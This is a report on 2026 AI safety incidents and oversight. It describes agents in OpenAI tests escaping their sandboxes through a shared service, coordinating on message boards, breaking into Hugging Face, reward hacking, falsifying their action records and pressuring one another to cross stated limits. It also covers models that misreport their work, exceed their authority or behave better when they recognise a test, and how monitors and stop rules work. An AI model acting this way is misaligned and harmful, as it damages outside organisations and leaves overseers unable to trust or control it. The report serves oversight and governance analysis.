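An upper bound on risk measured under one set of conditions can be too low for another. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified the data. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on its rate of falsification at about 1 in 6,700. Without the explanation, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or about 1 in 590. Applying the bound from the first set of runs to the second would have underestimated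 the risk more than tenfold.

The mix of tasks can have the same effect. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its task is impossible, and then only 1 time in 100. If 1 test task in 10,000 is impossible, the model misbehaves once in a million test runs. If users give it impossible tasks 1 time in 100, it misbehaves once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often, although the model has not changed.

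### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its users. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

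By 2026 models were mentioning tests more often. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days with the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. In November, OpenAI reported still more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

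More realistic tests help. When Astra redid the tasks from OpenAI's staff, it showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of them. After OpenAI left out every task in which Astra or Sol had shown such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is fairly good evidence that test recognition doesn't fully explain Astra's improvement on those tasks.

But OpenAI could leave out only the suspicions that the models had written down. Astra can do more than earlier models without any written reasoning, and it has more control over what it writes. Mowshowitz argues that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume that future Astra models will always recognise tests. His conclusion goes beyond the measurements, but the trend so far is in that direction.

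### How OpenAI came to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, weeks after GPT-6 Astra. It designed the new model to do complex tasks in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex with less human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release because of its internal tests.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had become less honest about which actions it had and hadn't taken, and worse at staying within its authority. Jain said it would continue a task without asking the user or turn to outside tools when that might be unsafe. The Journal did not name the two evaluations on which the model had done worse, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

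Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect: it was less prone to stopping before a task was finished, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted limits. The persistence that helps an agent get past a bug is dangerous when the obstacle is a safeguard.

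OpenAI cancelled the public release of this version but kept its base model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it planned to look for the cause of the problems, then give the base model more reinforcement learning that rewarded the right behaviour. The training pause OpenAI had announced a few days earlier was a separate decision, prompted by an incident with a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

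Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the cancellation part of the normal course of business. The model would not have been good for users, so the company did not release it. There is a good case that the tests worked, since they revealed the problems before the public had the model, and OpenAI acted on them the day before its annual developer conference. Comparing each model with its predecessor also makes a decline easier to spot, even when nobody knows how often either model would misbehave in real use.

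However, OpenAI found the problems after it had trained the model. An agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its actions can do harm during training or internal use, as other OpenAI models already had. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). That bar protects users, but not an outside organisation whose systems an agent reaches during training.

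The cancellation is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but not that they can make training safe. The evidence is also limited to faults that OpenAI already knew to look for. AISI's simulation of Astra relied on past incidents too, and AISI called finding entirely new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults that led to GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation. Unless OpenAI publishes the standards it applied to the two models, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or OpenAI lowered it.

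## Containing experiments and acting on warnings

In July 2026, agents taking a test of hacking ability at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI staff had seen the first warning more than six weeks earlier.

### A sandbox with a shared service

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block hacking.

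According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. But agents sometimes need to install extra software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal service called Artifactory, which did have internet access. Many experiments shared the same copy of this service and the same login, which connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate.

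The tasks were also a problem, because they included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. ExploitGym says that many of these probably can't be solved in the intended way. An agent given such a task has no honest way to earn the reward, like the agent whose faulty test required 2 + 2 to be 5.

Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

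### Warnings in May and June

On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task. The task depended on files on the internet, which the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get out through the software service and failed.

Four days later, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the service, partly by using information from the board.

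Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that some signals should have led to an earlier response. The people who led the security response in July did not know about the message board.

Stopping in May would have delayed some research models that no customer was waiting for. It was also the best time to stop, because the models were still learning. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as training went on, and had sometimes earned rewards for it. They had also become more likely to share data with each other without permission. By July, weeks of training had given the model practice with a message board and a route to the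 internet.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the software service. The next day a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

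They probably didn't know about the administrator access, which OpenAI reports finding on 5 July, but they knew that agents were communicating and moving around the network. Perhaps signs of hacking looked normal during a hacking test. Stopping would have meant losing the results of an evaluation that OpenAI could have run again. Instead, the agents kept control of the service for another week, running their own commands on it and sharing what they learned.

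### The halt in early July

Late on 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Responders investigated the next day and found an account that an agent had created, along with other signs of a takeover. They took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had rebuilt the service, closed the route the agents had used to gain control, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

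This time OpenAI had halted its cybersecurity tests, but it treated the problem as a software fault and repaired it. The leaders of the response missed the importance of the message board, even though one team had noticed it in May and responders had come across it again on 27 June. Nobody seems to have hidden the warning, so this resembles what Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

A longer halt would have delayed the test results, which OpenAI uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, so waiting would have set back safety work as well as the company's commercial plans. But it would have given staff time to ask why the agents had attacked the service. When the tests resumed, the same research model was working on the same impossible tasks, and its agents still shared a software service.

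Agents regained internet access within about a day, through a route the repair had not closed. By the evening of 8 July they had a new message board.

### The intrusion, 11 to 13 July

On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, agents began extracting confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. Over the weekend they ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems.

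No one at OpenAI knew about this, so no one could decide whether to stop the runs. The company already had automated monitors that checked its agents' written reasoning, but it used them for coding agents and many of its large training runs, not for these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it installed afterwards would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Staff could then have ended the runs and repeated them later, though repeating them would have been expensive because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and let some of them work for days.

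The attack slowed partly by luck. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Finding out whose agents they were

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that autonomous agents had carried out the whole attack, but that it did not know which model they were using. It had reported the attack to law enforcement.

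The company's investigators tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The investigators instead ran a freely downloadable model on their own computers, and advised other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

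By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool reported unusual activity. The alert did not identify the experiment responsible, so responders had to work that out before they could act. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took control of machines in a research cluster.

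On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them and had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July.

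Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing for its investigation. That leaves out staff time, the delays to research and the harm to Hugging Face. It's hard to say how much money an earlier stop would have saved, because rerunning the tests would also have been expensive. But OpenAI would have paid for the rerun, whereas much of the harm from continuing fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

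### What the agents were trying to do

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests never used the board. But among the 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

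Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which gave them the answer to any task. But some had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they started looking for ways to deceive it. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

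OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, although it agrees that the scorer was also a motive. Most agents seem to have had both aims. The investigators had AI models classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 sought access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

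Either aim is reward hacking, but the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. One hesitated to give up its large remaining budget, but agreed after other agents pressed it to "sacrifice". OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training in which agents had worked together on a shared task. The cooperation made containment harder, because an agent's discoveries stayed on the board after its run ended.

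At least 20% of the agents the investigators sampled showed an interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. But people also rely on those records to find out what happened.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined in. One decided that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real systems, but carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". So training had given the agents some idea of the limits, but messages from other agents often led them to ignore those limits.

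### Anthropic's review and a shared contractor

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs for cases where Claude models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. It found six runs in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's systems. Four of them hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The earliest was in April (Willison, 2026).

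All six runs used test environments belonging to Irregular, the security firm that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access.

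BTW Media reports that Opus 4.7 reached one company's credentials and working data, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an application before it stopped. The three models exploited basic weaknesses, whereas OpenAI's agents had discovered new flaws.

The three incidents therefore had a common cause and are not three independent signs of danger. But Irregular is a contractor that has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its test environments could affect several companies at once. In the July incident at OpenAI, however, the agents escaped from the company's own sandboxes. Meta also blamed its incident on a misconfigured test.

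Human error explains more of Anthropic's incidents than of OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents had to break out, while Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open, after being told that everything around them was simulated. Anthropic said it found no evidence that a model had pursued a goal of its own. Models may still need to learn to check whether they are in a simulation, because they can harm a real company if a tester wrongly tells them they are.

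Anthropic discovered its incidents about three months after the first one, and only because another company's accident prompted it to look. It stopped the affected tests on 23 July and told the three organisations on 27 July.

The review was large but covered only cybersecurity tests, so it could not show how often Claude had crossed a boundary during training or internal use. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. The first announcement is therefore best read as the result of one search rather than a complete count. This matters to investors as well as other companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading towards stock market listings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

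### Isolation and fewer shared services

OpenAI now runs risky code in sandboxes that separate it more strictly from the host computer. Two independent layers of controls limit what each sandbox can reach over the network. The company assumes that an agent will eventually break through some barrier, so it designed these controls so that a single failure should not give the agent internet access.

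OpenAI also removed the software service from these sandboxes. Any service that experiments share could give agents a route into other experiments or out of the sandbox. In Perrow's terms, this service had tightly coupled thousands of tests that were supposed to be separate, so a discovery by one agent could reach hundreds of others within hours. Removing it simplified the system, whereas another filter would have given the agents another component to attack.

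Isolation makes the tests less convenient because some tasks need outside software or web pages. OpenAI still allows certain experiments limited access through a service that stores copies of web pages. Agents used that service for unauthorised purposes in May, so these exceptions will need as much scrutiny as the isolation itself.

### Monitoring and the 30-minute limit

OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system works in stages, because examining everything closely would cost too much. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions.

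OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model as it runs adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run it. A company that spent $50 million running monitored agents would therefore pay about $10 million more to monitor them. That is within the range that experts gave for the computing costs of OpenAI's investigation, but a company pays for monitoring every year, even when there is no accident. OpenAI has not said what share of its total computing it monitors.

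Monitors that read an agent's reasoning would probably have worked well in July, since the agents wrote openly about cheating. They may work less well on later models. According to The Next Web, earlier OpenAI research found that the technique doesn't catch everything and can lead a model to hide its intentions. An AI monitor may also be too sympathetic to the agent it reviews. When METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July records, they found that it often adopted the agent's perspective.

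OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm; otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after it is flagged.

This rule would probably have changed what happened on 27 June. Responders had confirmed that the agents were misusing the network, so they could not have called the alarm false. They decided they didn't need to stop, but the new rule would have required them to have a reason to continue. Much would still depend on whether the monitoring system rated the alert as serious.

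On 19 July, a 30-minute limit would have expired at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. Responders could have met that limit only if they knew which runs to stop. OpenAI is building tools that let responders halt every run of a particular test at once.

An hour is too long for some kinds of harm. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to the message board 26 minutes after first extracting confidential data from its servers. The rule might have prevented the later spread through the company's systems, but only isolation could have prevented the first theft.

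### Security errors or misaligned agents?

These incidents can be read as ordinary security errors by the companies. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath*, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive compared OpenAI's failure to watch the message board to missing "agent monitoring 101". OpenAI gave many experiments the same login, left its monitors off and had no clear rule about who should stop a test. Security teams know how to fix such problems. Anthropic's incidents fit this reading even better, because someone had left the internet connected.

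Mowshowitz takes the other reading, that the models were misaligned and the errors merely gave them an opportunity. He cites Altman's remark that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". If Mowshowitz is right, better isolation only delays the next escape, since each new model will be better at finding gaps in it.

The early July repair is some evidence for this second reading. OpenAI fixed the flaw but not the model, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. METR also notes reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so the behaviour is not unique to one research model. However, the repair was narrow and left agents a shared service to attack, so their quick return does not show how long they would have taken to escape a well-isolated sandbox.

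Security errors explain how the agents got out, but not why so many continued after writing that the attack was outside their task. In later experiments, OpenAI added the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, and the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. That is encouraging for the products people use, but it also shows how much the company had depended on safeguards that it left out of its most dangerous tests.

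OpenAI is also trying to change what training rewards. Its new graders, automated systems that score an agent's work, give credit for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. An agent with an impossible task would then have an honest way to earn a reward, which the agents in July did not have. The company is also training agents to distrust instructions from sources with no authority over them.

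Isolation still matters under the second reading. A sandbox that holds for a day is very useful if a monitor can alert staff within the hour and they are willing to stop. In July the sandboxes did delay the agents, but nobody used the time.

In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites during the summer. OpenAI also said that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. This happened after weeks of work on the company's isolation measures, as expected under the second reading, but this time OpenAI stopped the run.

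## Deciding inside a company to stop, continue or restart

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue even though its agents were misusing the company's network. In September, the company stopped a run after one agent got past a restriction. Between the two decisions, OpenAI changed its rules on who must act and how quickly.

### Who can stop the work

Many people in an AI company can advise stopping, but few can order it. Some hazardous industries give that power to every worker. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people, US regulators required offshore operators to let any worker stop a job that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Only the person in overall charge of the work can decide when it is safe to resume. Stopping is therefore easier than restarting, as it was on the aircraft carriers where any sailor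 could abort a landing.

The authority to stop work doesn't help if nobody recognises the danger. Company policy allowed workers on Deepwater Horizon to stop a job, but when a pressure test on the well gave abnormal readings, the crew accepted a reassuring explanation and carried on.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is similar to the offshore one. It applies to the safety, security and research teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The rule depends on the monitoring system raising an alert, so it is less useful to an engineer worried about something the monitors have missed. A right to stop also doesn't help if nobody is watching, and test sessions can be long. In the Anthropic tests where models reached real computer systems, sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI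 Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

The committees above the on-call staff mostly advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive decides, and only the board can overrule him. At Google DeepMind, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. But Alphabet, its parent company, would probably make the final decision on a costly halt, and two founders hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused.

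Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says that the Trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To stop a training run against his wishes, it would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule him. That is far too slow when agents are already inside another company's systems, but it might be quick enough for deciding whether to start a training run next month.

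Before the share sale, the Trust was weaker than its powers suggested. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post, describes a board with seven seats. The Trust had the right to fill four of them, but one of those four was vacant. If the three directors chosen by the Trust had voted to stop a run and the other three to continue it, Amodei would have had the deciding vote.

Through a special share, the seven founders also have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust's governing agreement is not public, so outsiders can't see all the conditions under which the Trust could lose its powers.

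### When a board tried to use its authority

OpenAI's board had clear legal authority over the company in November 2023, when four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said only that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

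The directors were not trying to halt a particular model, and they might have kept more support if they had explained themselves. But a board that orders an expensive halt would face some of the same pressures. Staff can leave and continue the project elsewhere with investors' help. Anthropic's Trust has never tested its power in this way.

### How work outlives its first reason

The Manhattan Project is the best-documented case of a dangerous project continuing after its original purpose no longer applied. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, and he left on Christmas Eve. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why, so his departure could not prompt them to reconsider their own work.

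In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled why other scientists had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared that leaving would hurt their careers.

Germany surrendered in May 1945. In June a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. They warned that a surprise attack would make an arms race more likely. Four senior scientists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, reported that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war.

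Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the government to start work on the bomb, then organised a petition to President Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. The final version, with 70 signatures, was dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. It went up through the army officers who ran the project and reached the office of the secretary of war around the start of August, but it probably never reached Truman.

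Franck and Szilard objected to deliberate use of the bomb, not to the risk of an accident, and the war with Japan had given the project a new purpose that many people sincerely accepted. The parallel with AI is in how the decision was made. Nobody had arranged in advance to reconsider the project if Germany ceased to be a threat, and the bomb was nearly ready by the time Franck and Szilard objected. Critics also had to send their objections through the project's managers.

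Anthropic's reason for building frontier models is that a careful company can make the whole industry safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out that he was wrong. Rotblat's colleagues are a good reason to take that objection seriously, because most of them kept working without ever deciding that their original reason no longer mattered.

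### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted different kinds of work in 2026, and some of their pauses overlapped. Google has published less than either company about its decisions to stop or continue. In September it disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but according to KTVU, the disclosure followed an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting |
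| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 5 July | Cybersecurity tests | Not stated | Agents took over a shared software service | About two days | Service rebuilt |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL training of the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks for the training; until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
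| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | Astra work that met them | Possible Critical cyber capability | Varied by workload | Move to an upgraded environment |
| OpenAI, 25 September | Training of the latest models | Not stated | Agents' unauthorised behaviour | No end date given | "Additional safeguards" |
| Anthropic, from 23 July | Some cybersecurity evaluations, then higher-risk RL environments | Other evaluations and RL environments | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks for the RL environments | Not stated |
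| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | Filters against misuse were below standard | Open-ended | Better filters |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited internal use | Monitoring and controls needed strengthening | Not stated | Further testing and stronger controls |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research | No incident; security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January | Enough safety and security progress |

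The trigger for OpenAI's September pause is not entirely clear. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* connects it with agents' behaviour on government websites during the summer, which OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier. OpenAI puts more weight on the agent that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

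Anthropic's announcement of 30 November covered several decisions that news reports often merged. A six-week delay applied to pretraining, which comes long before release. The hold on a model's release had no fixed length and would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the automated filters that detect dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes this condition but describes the release as delayed by six weeks.

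### Was the pause in the IPO filing the same one?

On 26 October, five weeks before that announcement, NDTV reported that Anthropic had paused training of its next flagship model for more than a month, citing the company's filing to sell shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). If the report is literally correct, there must have been an earlier pause, because the halt that began in November had not yet started.

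However, according to the same report, the filing's risk section says that Anthropic had "delayed pre-training" of a new base model. A company can decide in October to delay training it had planned for November. Hindustan Times (2026) wrote that Anthropic wanted protections "before continuing the training process", which suggests that training had already begun, but this may be an inaccurate paraphrase of a postponed start.

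The other details match well. Both accounts concern pretraining of the next frontier model, and six weeks is more than a month. Both also give the security of the model's weights as a main reason. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, so a thief who copied them would have the model. Amodei's essay describes only one delay to pretraining, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which he writes that Anthropic "recently decided" on it. The two are probably the same event, though the public record doesn't confirm this. If they are, Anthropic had told investors about the delay before its shares began trading, and the essay added the dates, the alignment work and the condition for restarting.

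### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple rule compares what a delay costs with the accidents it prevents. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the probability of a serious accident if the company goes ahead now, p<sub>1</sub> the probability if it waits, L the loss from an accident and C the cost of waiting. The delay pays when

(p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) × L > C

Suppose a six-week delay costs $2 billion and an accident would cost $100 billion. These numbers are invented, as are the probabilities below. The delay pays if it lowers the probability of an accident by more than 2 percentage points.

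| Case | Risk now | Risk after waiting | Expected loss avoided | Worth $2 billion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk, time used well | 5% | 2% | $3 billion | Yes |
| High risk, time half as useful | 5% | 3.5% | $1.5 billion | No |
| High risk, time not used | 5% | 5% | $0 | No |
| Low risk, all of it removed | 1% | 0% | $1 billion | No |

Whether to wait depends on whether the starting risk is nearer 1% or 5%, and people with the same evidence can easily disagree by more than a factor of five. At NASA, managers' and engineers' estimates of risk differed by a factor of 1,000. Someone who wants to go ahead can therefore justify it by choosing a low starting estimate, without making any mistake in the arithmetic.

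The answer also depends on what the company does with the time. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work, has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues. These are good signs that the company is not wasting the time, but they measure effort rather than risk, since the number of issues fixed does not show how many remain or how serious they are.

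The rule also doesn't specify whose losses count. If the company would pay only a tenth of the cost of an accident, lowering the risk from 5% to 2% reduces its expected loss by $0.3 billion, which is less than the delay costs it. The delay is still worthwhile when everyone's losses are counted. In July, for example, Hugging Face bore much of the harm from tests that OpenAI had chosen to run.

A company can sometimes do better by paying for a test before deciding on a long delay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it has a 30% chance of causing the $100 billion accident; otherwise it is harmless. The expected loss is $3 billion. A six-week delay that removes all the risk costs $2 billion, so it gains $1 billion on average. A shorter test costing $0.5 billion, followed by the long delay only if the test shows the model is dangerous, costs $0.7 billion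 on average and gains $2.3 billion.

OpenAI did something like this in August, when it held back its largest run and used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour. But the advantage depends on how good the test is. If the test misses half of the dangerous models, the average gain falls to $0.9 billion, slightly less than the company would get by waiting. When models can recognise tests, waiting and using the time to improve isolation may be safer.

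### Pressure from investors and staff

Companies make these calculations while rivals are releasing models. Within a week of Amodei's September call for a slowdown, three sources said Anthropic was considering a new release before its IPO to counter GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). This shows that competition affected Anthropic's plans even while its chief executive was arguing for restraint, though considering a release isn't reckless, and a company can slow its training while still selling finished models.

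Anthropic also has to pay for computing power it has already ordered. Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

Anthropic's public shareholders can't vote to end a pause. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that together they have at most 49.9% of votes on general matters, and the Trust chooses most of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its stated mission and the people its conduct affects against shareholders' profits. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes the result as insulation from investor pressure.

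That insulation covers votes but not the share price. If a long halt lowered the price, the people who decided on it could become much poorer. Amodei's holding of about 245 million shares was worth roughly $26 billion on 30 November, though he and the other founders have pledged to give most of their wealth away. A lower price could also hurt any staff who own shares and make it harder for the company to raise more money, which it may want to do.

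On the day of the announcement, however, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, the Associated Press reported, so at least one delay did not frighten investors. The rise is only weak evidence that they like delays, because they had probably already learned of this one from the filing, and other news may have moved the price. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks. Investors might react differently to a six-month halt, since a six-week delay is a small part of the future they were paying for.

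Some staff and former staff wanted Anthropic to do much more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke there. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

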